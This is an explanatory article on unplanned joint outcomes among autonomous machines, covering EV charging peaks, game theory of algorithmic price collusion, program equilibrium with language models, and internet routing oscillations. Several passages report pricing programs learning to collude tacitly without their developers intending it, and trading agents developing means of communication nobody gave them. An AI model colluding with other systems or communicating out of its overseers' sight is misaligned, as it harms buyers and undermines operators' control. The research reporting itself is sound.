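# Uncontrolled cooperation among autonomous machines

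## What uncontrolled cooperation between machines means

Uncontrolled cooperation between machines occurs when devices or programs that belong to different parties act together and produce a result that none of those parties chose. Researchers look for it among car chargers, internet routers, self-driving cars, shops' pricing programs, and software agents that run on large language models. Power engineers call it "rebound peaks", economists call it tacit collusion, and computer scientists call it emergent behaviour.

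The electric car charger is the simplest of these machines. A district might have a few hundred households with electric cars and chargers from several makers. All the owners buy electricity on a tariff that drops at ten in the evening, and each has set the charger, or the app that controls it, to fill the car as cheaply as possible. People get home and plug in around six, and at ten all the chargers start. A home charger draws 5 to 12 kilowatts, enough to more than double the most that an ordinary house can draw, according to *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024). The district then has a new peak in demand at an hour that used to be quiet, though no owner asked for one and the chargers sent each other no messages.

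Utilities had seen this peak in trials by 2015, and it became known as the "timer peak", according to *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (Alexeenko and Bitar, 2021). Yet the cars have time to spare. In an American study of more than 8,000 owners that the paper cites, cars charging overnight usually finished within three hours but stayed plugged in for twelve on average.

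An autonomous machine is a device or program that chooses actions from its inputs without a person approving each one. The charger qualifies, even though its only choice is when to start. *Managing Risk for the Internet of Things*, a policy paper on networked devices, describes gadgets that "decide" in this way, by preprogrammed rules that the user may be unable to inspect. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys a machine and sets its goals and limits. In the district, the operator is the car owner, not the maker or the electricity company. A joint outcome, such as the ten o'clock peak, is a result that depends on what several machines do together rather than on any one of them alone.

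A formula for sizing transformers shows where the joint part comes in. A transformer is the last link between the grid and the home, and one often serves fewer than a dozen houses. Bailey and colleagues take the formula from work by Boiteux and Stasi in 1964:

required capacity = Σ (q + λ·K·σ), summed over the households

Here q is a household's average peak demand, σ measures how irregular its demand is, K measures how much its surges coincide with everyone else's, and λ is a safety margin. Buying a charger raises σ, and putting every charger on the same night tariff can also raise K. An owner can work out q and σ from the household's own meter, but not K, which is defined only in relation to other households.

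### Three channels

Machines can affect one another by exchanging messages, using pooled data, or reacting to the same signal or surroundings, and all three happen in road traffic.

Machines can bargain by exchanging messages. The *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), from the engineering body SAE, covers vehicles that seek agreement on a plan, such as a coordinated merge. Under the definition in *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), from the EU-funded glossary CCAM Taxonomy, vehicles send one another plans and accept or reject them, and each needs the authority to agree. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) presents a practical implementation of such negotiation for cars that cut in.

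Machines can pool data without agreeing to anything. In an example from the CCAM Taxonomy's *Status-sharing cooperation*, equipment at a crosswalk alerts nearby vehicles to an approaching pedestrian. Each vehicle may combine the alert with data from its own sensors, and then plans its own actions.

The third channel needs no data link between the machines. Deng, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) begin their comparison of driving methods with vehicles of this kind, which act only on what their sensors perceive. The chargers also use this channel, since they have only the tariff in common. It is the hardest channel to police because an inspector who went through the chargers' communications would find no messages between them, whereas a negotiated merge can leave a log of who proposed what.

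### Designed, tacit, correlated, failed

Four different things go by the name of machines "working together", or failing to.

The merging cars follow a protocol, a published set of rules for the messages machines exchange and how they respond to them. Somebody wrote those rules in order to get smooth merges. When smooth merges result, that is designed cooperation, and there is nothing uncontrolled about it. (A protocol can still have side effects that its authors never considered.)

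Tacit coordination is acting together by watching and adjusting to one another, with no message or agreement. The standard worry is that two shops' pricing programs might each learn that the other will match a price cut, and both might then stop cutting prices.

Machines can appear to cooperate when they are only doing the same thing because they share a rule, a model or a signal, without responding to one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two systems' decisions can be correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and that this correlation is necessary but not sufficient for working together. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether a machine would behave differently if the others were gone. A pricing program that has learned to match its rival would, but a charger on a night tariff would still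 start at ten if every other charger in the district were unplugged.

Machines can also fail to cooperate, either through miscoordination, where their goals are compatible but they don't act together well, or through conflict, where their goals diverge.

The charger example is correlated behaviour and not, strictly speaking, cooperation. Nor is it emergent behaviour as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines it, which must arise through interaction and cannot be deduced from the single components. Anyone with a list of the chargers' settings could predict the ten o'clock peak by adding them up. The example belongs to the subject as a limiting case because a transformer overheats whether the chargers colluded or merely shared a tariff, and because the remedies overlap. Staggering the machines, scheduling them centrally and changing the signal are all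 options that don't depend much on why the machines acted at the same time.

A change in how prices are set can also move machines across this boundary. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) simulated 100 German households, half of them with cars that charge when the hourly wholesale price is low. With prices fixed in advance, the neighbourhood's peak draw from the grid rose by 260%, even after an adjustment for the extra electricity the cars use. When the price instead responded to the whole national fleet, so that a cheap hour became more expensive as more cars charged in it, the peak rose by only 5%. The cars and their owners' goals were the same in both runs, and the chargers exchanged no messages in either, but in the second run each charger reacted to the others through the price. They settled into an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing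 its own choice alone.

That is a benign case of mutual adjustment. It depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting what their customers' cars will do, and anecdotal evidence mentioned by Hirth suggests they do not yet do so. It also weakens where electric cars cluster in particular neighbourhoods. A night tariff with hours fixed in advance provides no such feedback.

### Testing whether nobody chose it

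It is easy to claim after the fact that no operator chose the result. One can check this claim by asking which settings each operator chose, what each could foresee, and whether changing one machine would have changed the result.

Each owner in the district set a goal (cheap charging) and perhaps a time by which the car had to be ready. None set a district-wide load. *Managing Risk for the Internet of Things* describes a case in which hackers turn thousands of home air conditioners to full power on a day of high demand. The strain on the grid might look much the same, but the hackers chose it. Sometimes the operator has set nothing. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) explains British rules that require home chargers to come pre-set to avoid hours of high demand. Owners learn of the setting at first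 use and can change or remove it. If they leave it alone, the answer to the first question has to include the maker and the government.

An outcome that no operator chose may still have been foreseen by somebody else. A car owner knows about one car and one tariff, and probably has no idea how many neighbours have made the same choice. Officials know more, and the same memorandum warns that chargers switching all at once, for instance after a power cut, could destabilise the grid, so it requires each charger to wait a random time before switching.

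The third question is awkward for small groups. Removing one charger out of a few hundred barely changes the district's peak, but a few cars are enough to overload a small transformer, and there a single charger may cause the overload. Hammond and colleagues describe a starker case from 2011, in which two sellers' programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. Stopping either program would have ended the escalation, but since this was true of both, the price was not one seller's choice. The test for a small group is whether the result depends on one machine in a way that it does not depend on the others.

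The test does not imply that an unchosen outcome is bad. Nobody chose Hirth's 5% either, and most grids could absorb it. When the simulated cars could also feed power back, the neighbourhood's peak export to the grid fell by 6%, apparently because the cars charged on midday solar power. Whether an outcome is good often depends on which part of the system one considers. The night tariff in the field experiment by Bailey and colleagues eased the evening peak for the wider electricity system but added to the strain on local transformers by bunching the cars' charging. Darius and colleagues conclude more generally that good behaviour by the parts does not always produce a good result for the whole, nor bad behaviour a bad one. One has to judge the effect by how well the whole system serves its purpose.

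### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, give the most widely useful classification of what can go wrong. They sort the problems by whether people want the machines to cooperate and by how far the machines' objectives coincide.

Miscoordination occurs when machines that share a goal fail to coordinate. In a small experiment designed to show this, two language models directed cars out of the way of an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right, the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Both rules are good on their own, but they are incompatible. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

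Conflict covers machines whose objectives partly differ. The report defines it broadly, as any outcome for which there was an alternative that would have left someone better off and no one worse off. This includes war and overfishing. The report also gives the everyday example of an automated assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

Collusion is the opposite problem, in which machines cooperate when people would rather they did not. The usual victims are buyers, who pay a supracompetitive price, meaning one higher than competition would produce. Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, which involves communication, from tacit collusion, which does not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will apply to machines whose communication may look nothing like ours. They also point out that a program can learn to collude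 simply because collusion is profitable, without its developer intending it.

The division matters for forecasting. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of the other two problems, which may get worse as the systems become more capable, because they come from the machines' goals.

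The chargers fit this scheme badly. Their peak counts as conflict under the broad definition, because staggered starts would give every owner the same cheap overnight charging and spare the transformer, but no charger opposes another. "Homogeneity and correlated failures" is a closer match, though the report lists it as a cause of trouble rather than as one of the three failure modes. The report's example is a population of AI agents that share the same faults because they run on a handful of similar underlying models.

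### What each kind of evidence can establish

More of the evidence on this subject comes from models and experiments than from events. Of the thirteen case studies in Hammond and colleagues' report, three are historical, seven come from earlier research, and three are experiments the team ran because nothing better was available. When the report came out in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report* that most of the dynamics it described "have not yet emerged".

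Theory can prove that a result follows from its assumptions. The transformer formula shows that bunched charging requires more capacity, other things being equal, but not how much real owners bunch. Simulations produce numbers, but these depend on the simulations' assumptions. Hirth reviewed 38 simulation studies of price-driven charging, and nearly all of them found a new peak. However, 34 had fixed the price in advance, so they don't count as 34 independent confirmations.

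Laboratory experiments are better at establishing causes because the experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest constant, as with the two driving conventions. Their weakness is the artificial setting. The driving experiment used simulated scenes and models that are now several generations old. Tests on real devices partly address this weakness. Bailey and colleagues randomly assigned 202 real cars to different charging schemes, so they can attribute differences in charging to the schemes with some confidence. But the cars they grouped onto each "virtual transformer" did not actually share a transformer.

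Market records cover real sales at full scale. But sellers don't adopt pricing programs at random, so if a petrol station's margins rise after it adopts one, the program may or may not be the reason. An incident report can show that something is possible, as the case of the $24 million textbook does. Incident reports can't show how often it happens, because nobody files one when pricing programs work normally.

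Expert analysis looks furthest into the future and has the least evidence behind it. Darius and colleagues work through scenarios for a future electricity grid in which trading agents herd, collude tacitly, or develop a means of communication that nobody gave them. A grid engineer could use those scenarios to list things to watch for, but not to estimate how often any of them will happen.

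## Why it can pay machines to cooperate

The chargers on the night tariff acted together simply because their settings matched. Two rival shops' pricing programs need an incentive to keep prices high, because either could take the other's customers by cutting its price. If both prices stay high for long, a cut must lose more money than it brings in. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain how this happens without any agreement.

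### A single encounter

The explanation starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has a version about caps. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red. Each likes the other's colour better, and would like best of all to own both caps. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his cap, and the same goes for Rose. So both keep the cap they like less.

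For two shops, suppose that a day's profits look like this:

| | B keeps its price high | B cuts its price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps its price high | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 0, B earns 18 |
| A cuts its price | A earns 18, B earns 0 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B keeps its price high, A earns 18 by cutting its own price and 10 by keeping it high. If B cuts, A earns 4 by cutting too and nothing by keeping its price high. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so on a single day both cut and each earns 4. Game theorists call keeping the price high "cooperating" and cutting it "defecting".

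### The same encounter every day

Shops compete repeatedly, so a price cut today can lead to lower profits later if the other shop retaliates. The simplest threat is permanent retaliation, in which a shop keeps its price high as long as the other does, but charges the low price forever after a single cut.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the future counts. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of profit due in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it falls if interest rates rise or if there may be no next round. Let c be the payoff from cooperating, d the payoff from defecting once, and p the payoff in each round of punishment. The two courses are then worth:

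cooperate throughout: c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ)

defect now: d + δp + δ²p + … = d + δp/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

The numerator is what a shop gains on the day it cheats, and the denominator is how far its profit drops the next day. With c = 10, d = 18 and p = 4, the threshold is 8/14, or about 0.57. At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating is worth 20 and cheating 22, so the shops cheat. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 25 and cheating 24, so they keep the high price.

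A threat also has to be believable. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, gives two conditions for retaliation to work. It must cost the cheat enough to deter cheating, and carrying it out must be in the firms' own interest. Permanent price cutting meets the second condition because, if the other shop is going to charge the low price every day, doing the same is the best reply. The shops must also not know which day is the last. If they did, neither would have anything to lose by cutting its price on that day. Since both would cut then anyway, neither would have anything to lose by cutting the day before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier day.

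More sellers make cooperation harder. Ivaldi and colleagues consider n equal sellers of an identical product who share a monopoly profit. Each gets 1/n of the profit by cooperating, almost all of it for one round by slightly undercutting the rest, and nothing once the price war begins. Putting those payoffs into the condition gives a threshold of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, about 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. A smaller seller has more reason to undercut, because it gains more by doing so and loses less in the price war. If one of two sellers has only a fifth of the market, its threshold is 0.8.

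### Fast reactions and good visibility

These thresholds look easy to meet. If interest were the only reason to discount the future, eight sellers could hold a monopoly price at any interest rate up to about 14% per round, and banks charge far less than that per day. A more common obstacle is how long a cheat can sell at the lower price before the others respond.

Ivaldi and colleagues show that if two sellers can change their prices only every T periods, the discount factor they need to keep the price up rises from 0.5 to 0.5 raised to the power 1/T. If a product has a 5% chance each day of going off the market for good, the daily discount factor is about 0.95. Sellers need a factor of 0.5 if they reprice daily, about 0.91 if weekly, and about 0.98 if monthly, so only the monthly sellers can't keep the price up. When a program checks a rival's website every few minutes, a rival that undercuts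 it gains only a few minutes of extra sales.

The American government has used the same logic in reverse, to discourage suppliers from cooperating. It bought vaccines in bulk, so suppliers competed in fewer, larger auctions. A supplier that undercut the others then won a larger contract, and the others had to wait longer to retaliate.

To retaliate, a seller also has to notice that its rival cut its price. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues adapt from earlier work, each of two sellers sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes by chance. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If it never retaliated in such cases, the rival would undercut it and go unpunished. So it has to start a price war even when demand vanished by chance, which makes cooperation less profitable. If demand vanishes in one round out of five, the minimum discount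 factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If it vanishes in half of them, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

Programs can read online prices directly, which removes much of this doubt. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) lists transparency and frequency of interaction as the two market features through which algorithms could make collusion more likely. A note submitted to the OECD adds that pricing software offers a predictable way to retaliate, and that the risk is mainly in concentrated markets with very similar products.

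But algorithms don't shift every factor in favour of collusion. A table from the OECD's background paper, reprinted by Competition Policy International (2017), rates their effect on entry barriers as ambiguous, and their effect through innovation and cost differences as working against collusion. Entry matters because a firm has less to lose from a price war if its profits may disappear anyway. If there is an even chance in each later round that a newcomer enters and sells at cost, the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to 0.67 by the formula in Ivaldi and colleagues' report.

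Reacting quickly can even make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studies partners who see one another's actions only imperfectly. When the interest rate is small, shortening the time for which actions stay fixed reduces the possibilities for cooperation, and so does reporting information sooner. An hour of sales is much weaker evidence than a month of sales about whether a rival has cheated, and a program that reacts to every dip will start many price wars when no one has cheated. Fast reactions help machines cooperate when they can see one another's actions clearly, but it may be better for them to wait when they can't.

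### Many possible outcomes

Cooperation can last if δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p), but it won't necessarily begin. Charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium, however patient the shops are. In the simple case with identical products, two sellers above the threshold can sustain any price from cost up to the monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory does not predict which of these equilibria an industry will reach. They also point out that sellers who never talk may not know what counts as cheating. A seller may be unsure, for example, whether a Christmas promotion is a breach.

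In one experiment, language models often failed to cooperate even in repeated games, where cooperation can be an equilibrium. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas under several sets of rules, and scored the results so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated. The average was 0.07 in single encounters and 0.59 when the same partners met repeatedly. When partners changed every round but could see one another's records, it was between 0.23 and 0.32, depending on how much of the record they saw. The paper proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium in all the repeated versions if the chance of another round is high enough. That chance was 0.8 in the experiment, and the formula above gives a threshold of only 0.5 for the paper's prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner.

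So the repeated game is best read as a list of cooperative outcomes that could last. Simulations are needed to test whether pricing programs that learn by trial and error reach those outcomes, and whether they keep prices high by retaliating.

### Pooled data

When the two shops cooperate, each earns 10 instead of 4, and their customers pay the difference. Machines can also cooperate in ways that create something useful, most clearly by pooling data.

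Suppose that a car on its own detects 10% of the hazards on a stretch of road, such as ice or a lost exhaust pipe. It misses the other 90%. If twenty cars share what they detect, and their detections are independent, the chance that all of them miss a given hazard is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.12. Each car then has access to about 88% of the hazards. In general, n cars that each detect a share q have access to:

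1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The early members add the most. Five cars reach 41% and ten reach 65%, while the twentieth adds little more than one percentage point.

The benefit of pooling depends heavily on whether the cars detect hazards independently. If all twenty have the same camera and software, they may detect the same 10% of hazards and miss the rest, in which case pooling adds nothing. Real fleets presumably fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Pooling also combines the cars' false alarms. If each car independently reports a hazard on 1% of clear stretches, the chance of at least one false alarm among twenty cars is about 18%. Ignoring hazards reported by only one car would reduce that chance to under 2%, but it would also reduce detection from 88% to 61%.

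Sharing creates a version of the prisoner's dilemma. A car that reads the pool's reports but sends none still has access to 88%, because it can combine its own detections with everyone else's. It saves the resources needed to send reports, while each of the other nineteen cars loses a little over one percentage point. If every car did the same, each would be back at 10%. One remedy, a mild form of retaliation, is to give access only to cars that contribute.

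The gains are also uneven between companies. If a maker with twenty cars on the road pools with a rival that has one, the rival goes from 10% to 89% and the big maker from 88% to 89%. The big maker may well decide that the extra point isn't worth helping a competitor, even though drivers as a group would be far better off.

Cooperation may also harm people who had no say in it. A report of ice at a particular bend and time also records where somebody's car was. If the pool sends twenty cars around a blocked road, the people who live on the detour get the traffic.

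### Programs that read each other's code

Retaliation needs a future. Programs have another route to cooperation because, unlike a shopkeeper, a program can be open to complete inspection. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from an observation that goes back to the computing pioneer John von Neumann: a program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Suppose that each player in a prisoner's dilemma, instead of choosing a move, hands in a program that will see the other player's program before it moves. Tennenholtz's program has one rule:

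if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect

If both shops hand in this program, the texts match, both prices stay high and each shop earns 10. If one shop hands in anything else, the texts differ, the other shop's program cuts its price, and the deviating shop earns at most 4. Neither shop gains by switching alone, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Because the punishment takes effect in the same round as the offence, the equilibrium holds even if the shops meet only once, and it needs no discount factor.

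The trick fails easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that changing a comment in one copy, which doesn't affect what the program does, is enough to make the two copies defect against each other. Two companies writing their software separately would not produce identical programs by accident.

Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs do cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed the other way, a program that simulates its opponent and copies what it does. If two programs do only this, the simulations never end, because each program simulates the other simulating it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes the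 fix: with a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating anything. Eventually this happens in one of the nested simulations, and the answer passes back up the chain. With ε at 5%, the chain is twenty steps long on average. A rival that always cuts its price can exploit this slightly. In the shops' game, it would get 18 one time in twenty and 4 the rest of the time, an average of 4.7, which is still far below the 10 it would earn by cooperating.

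Practice has lagged behind theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Glass adds that proofs have worked only for programs written in a special-purpose logical language.

Language models may change this because they can read ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Glass instead had a language model apply strategies written in plain English, with each side able to read the other's. The winner of the nine strategies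 shared with exactly those that would share with it. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last. The ranking depends on which strategies enter, though, because a taker earns more when more of the others share unconditionally.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to devices on sale today. Shops don't publish their pricing code, and a charger can't read its neighbour's code. Even if the code were shown, the other side would have to be able to check that it was the code actually running. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each side can change what its program does without the other detecting it, the possible outcomes shrink to those of the ordinary game. In the paper's experiments, greater transparency brought more cooperation.

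Open code can be a safeguard because regulators can audit it more easily, but if competitors can read it too, they get the visibility they need to collude. Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. As in the repeated game, then, the theory doesn't determine which outcome will emerge.

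### The machine, its owner and its maker

Cooperation "pays" a pricing program when it raises the number the program is built to maximise, though the program itself receives no money. A developer decided what goes into that number, and an owner put the program to work. What raises the number may differ from what the developer intended or what benefits the owner.

In the theory, the discount factor stands for a firm's patience. In a learning program it is often just a setting, which a developer may have picked because the program learned well with it. A shopkeeper who plans to trade for thirty years may be running a program that gives little weight to profits beyond tomorrow. With the profits above, that program would undercut the rival at any setting below 0.57. The reverse case is more worrying, because a shopkeeper who would never fix prices may run a program with a setting of 0.95, for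 which high prices backed by retaliation are a stable outcome, even though nobody in the shop chose that outcome.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner stress that a language-model agent acts for a particular person or company, whose interests it is supposed to protect. A customer-service agent shouldn't bend the refund policy for a caller who keeps ringing back, and an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't accept a compromise if a better deal is available. Training such agents to be generous is therefore a poor way to get them to cooperate. They think cooperation between these agents has to come from incentives that benefit both sides.

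A charger company, by contrast, makes its money when somebody buys the charger. A new peak at ten in the evening or a strained transformer costs it nothing directly, but it does care whether the charger will work with whatever else the customer owns.

### Common standards and learned trust

This is the main commercial reason for makers to adopt a common protocol. Matter is a shared standard for smart-home devices, backed by Apple, Google and Amazon among others. A company that makes light bulbs can support Matter and sell to households that use any of those firms' systems, instead of writing separate software for each. The Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP) does a similar job between charging stations and the software that manages them. A business that runs public chargers can buy stations from several makers, control them all from one system, and keep that system if it later changes supplier.

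Gershenson and Heylighen (2004), in *Protocol Requirements for Self-organizing Artifacts*, argued for open standards long before Matter existed. Their example is a household that buys a ventilation system and, five years later, a fire detector. An engineer has to connect the two by hand, because nobody designed the ventilation system to receive a signal from a fire detector. People who expect this put off buying, or have to buy everything from one company. With an open standard they can buy one device at a time, so the market grows. The company that promotes the standard gets free publicity, and users write updates for one another at no cost to the company.

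The argument is strongest for small makers and newcomers. A company that already sells most of the devices in the average home has less to gain, for the same reason as the car maker with the big fleet. It may also prefer customers who can't easily leave.

A standard for what messages mean leaves open which devices should help each other, and Gershenson and Heylighen's treatment of that question is the more original part of their paper. They imagine a traveller whose pocket computer asks the machines at an airport for directions and flight times. Some of those machines serve only paying customers, some will give a departure time but not the number of passengers, and a few may belong to fraudsters. No manufacturer could list them all in advance, so the device has to learn which ones to cooperate with.

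One proposal combines two older ideas. The first is tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating with devices that cooperate and stopping with those that don't. It works, but requires a history with each partner. The second is to cooperate with any device that has a familiar "tag", such as a brand, a model or a list of protocols. This needs no history, but it excludes devices just because their tags are unfamiliar. In the combined version, one device makes a request and the other either helps or refuses. Each result raises or lowers a trust score for the other device's tag, not for the individual machine, and the score sets how likely the device is to make or accept the next request. After a few successful exchanges with one airport's display boards, a device is more likely to cooperate with the next board that has the same tag.

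Gershenson and Heylighen expected clusters to form, with devices of one owner or organisation helping each other and withholding help from rivals' devices. They also expected some groups to seek out others with complementary abilities. They ran no simulations, and said the idea would need extensive ones. It could go wrong if a fraudster copied a trusted tag, or if a few early refusals made a device stop cooperating with an entire brand. The clusters would be fully joint outcomes, since they would depend on which devices happened to meet first, and neither the makers nor the owners would have chosen them.

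## How sensible local rules add up to an outcome nobody set

The internet consists of separately run networks whose routers jointly determine where traffic goes, without a person approving each change. Each operator writes its own rules for choosing routes, usually to save money or avoid a slow link. Even if every rule is sensible, the routers may keep changing routes forever or settle on a route that nobody wanted.

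### How networks choose routes

About 75,000 of these networks existed in 2023, with nearly half a million known links between them, according to *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023). They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces to its neighbours that it can reach a block of addresses. Any neighbour that uses the route adds its own number to the path's list of networks, and may announce the longer path to its own neighbours. Routers discard any path that already includes their own network, which prevents loops. When a router knows several paths to the same destination, it picks the one with the highest "local preference", a number that the operator assigns. It compares path lengths only if the preferences tie, and uses a series of further tie-breakers if the lengths tie too. Operators mostly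 keep their preferences secret because the preferences reflect business deals.

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, reduced routing between networks to a mathematical problem. For a single destination, every other network ranks the paths it will accept. A path through a neighbour is available only while the neighbour is using the rest of that path. An assignment of paths to networks is stable if each network has the highest-ranked path available to it. Such an assignment is an equilibrium, but it need not be the best arrangement for the networks as a group.

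### Three networks that never settle

Some sets of rankings have no stable assignment. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) gives an example with three networks, A, B and C, arranged in a ring, each with a direct link to the destination D. A prefers to reach D through B, B through C, and C through A, perhaps because each operator's own link is congested. If the preferred route is not available, each uses its direct link, and none accepts a longer path.

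A can go through B only while B is using its direct link. If B has switched to going through C, the path from A would be A–B–C–D, which A's rules do not allow. So A's rules always make it choose the opposite of what B is doing. In the same way, B chooses the opposite of C, and C the opposite of A.

There are eight possible combinations. If all three networks use their direct links, each finds its preferred route open and wants to switch. If all three try to go through a neighbour, none of the routes reaches D, and all three have to go back. In each of the other six combinations, exactly one network has a reason to change, and its change leads to the next row of this table:

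| A | B | C | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| through B | direct | direct | B switches to C, which is using its direct link |
| through B | through C | direct | A loses its route and goes back to its direct link |
| direct | through C | direct | C switches to A, which is using its direct link |
| direct | through C | through A | B loses its route and goes back to its direct link |
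| direct | direct | through A | A switches to B, which is using its direct link |
| through B | direct | through A | C loses its route and goes back to its direct link |

The last change restores the first row, so the networks repeat the sequence in the table indefinitely. They never settle because three networks in a ring can't each do the opposite of the next one, though four could by alternating.

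No operator chose the oscillation. Each set a ranking without seeing the other two, and removing any one of the three from the ring would end it, so the oscillation can't be attributed to any single one.

Such a conflict can also stay hidden. Griffin and colleagues describe a similar group of four networks, which is stable as long as the fourth has a working direct link that it prefers to every other route. If that link fails, no stable assignment is left. The operators could run these networks without trouble until a cable breaks, and the conflict would then appear even though none of them had changed a setting.

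### Two networks with two stable states

The problem is different with only two networks, A and B, that each prefer to reach D through the other. Their routes are stable when one network uses its direct link and the other goes through it. Which network ends up using its direct link depends on which one moves first. If both always moved at the same instant, they would keep switching together between their direct and indirect routes.

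Two stable states matter more when somebody intended one of them. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes how a network can get stuck in the unintended one. A company buys its main internet connection from a provider, M, and a standby connection from another provider, S. S buys its connection from a larger carrier, L, which exchanges traffic with M free of charge. The company marks the route it announces to S as "backup only", so S uses the standby link only if it knows of no other route to the company.

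At first this works. M announces its route to L, and L announces it to S. S now knows a short route over the standby link and a long one through L and M. Because of the mark, S uses the long one, so the standby link stays idle.

Then the company's link to M fails. M and L withdraw their announcements. S switches to the standby link and announces this route to L, which passes it on to M. All the company's traffic arrives over the standby link, as the company wanted.

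The problem starts when the main link comes back and M announces its route to L again. L is set to prefer routes through its paying customers. S is a customer and M pays it nothing, so L keeps its route through S and never announces the one through M to S. S therefore has no other route and keeps using the standby link. Traffic from both L and S stays off the main link even though it is working again.

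Every network here is following its rules, and waiting doesn't fix the problem. To get its traffic back onto the main connection, the company has to cut the standby connection while that connection is carrying the traffic. With two standby providers, it would have to cut both connections at once, even though only one carries traffic at a time. In another of Griffin and Huston's examples, a company uses two links, each the main link for half of its addresses and the backup for the other half. If this arrangement gets stuck, resetting either connection alone won't fix it. The company has to withdraw both backup announcements and go without a backup for an unpredictable length of time.

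The company's engineers would also have trouble finding the cause, which lies partly in L's settings. Griffin and Huston conclude that no single administrator has enough local information to diagnose the problem.

### Dispute wheels

The examples with two and three networks share a structure that Griffin and colleagues call a dispute wheel. Picture the destination as the hub and some networks spaced around the rim. Network i has a path to the hub, its spoke Qᵢ, and a path along the rim to the next network, Rᵢ. The arrangement is a dispute wheel if every network on the rim ranks the neighbour's spoke at least as high as its own:

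rank of (Rᵢ followed by Qᵢ₊₁) ≥ rank of Qᵢ, for every i, with the first network following the last

Griffin and colleagues proved that if the rankings contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment. A simplified version of BGP always reaches it, and this guarantee still holds if any set of links fails.

The proof that a stable assignment exists builds a tree of routes outward from the destination. At each step it adds the networks whose best remaining path leads straight into the tree. If the tree stops growing before it includes every network, each network next to it must prefer a path that first passes through other networks outside the tree. The last network on that path before the tree must also prefer a path through others outside it. Because the number of networks is finite, repeating this step eventually leads back to a network already visited, and the resulting loop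 is a dispute wheel.

A short calculation shows why the problem would not arise if all networks simply chose the cheapest path by a common measure of cost. Write AB for the cost of the link from A to B, and so on. For the ring of three to have its preferences, the costs would have to satisfy:

AB + BD ≤ AD

BC + CD ≤ BD

CA + AD ≤ CD

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the common terms leaves AB + BC + CA ≤ 0, which is impossible if all three are positive. So a dispute wheel requires operators to disagree about what makes a route good, which BGP allows.

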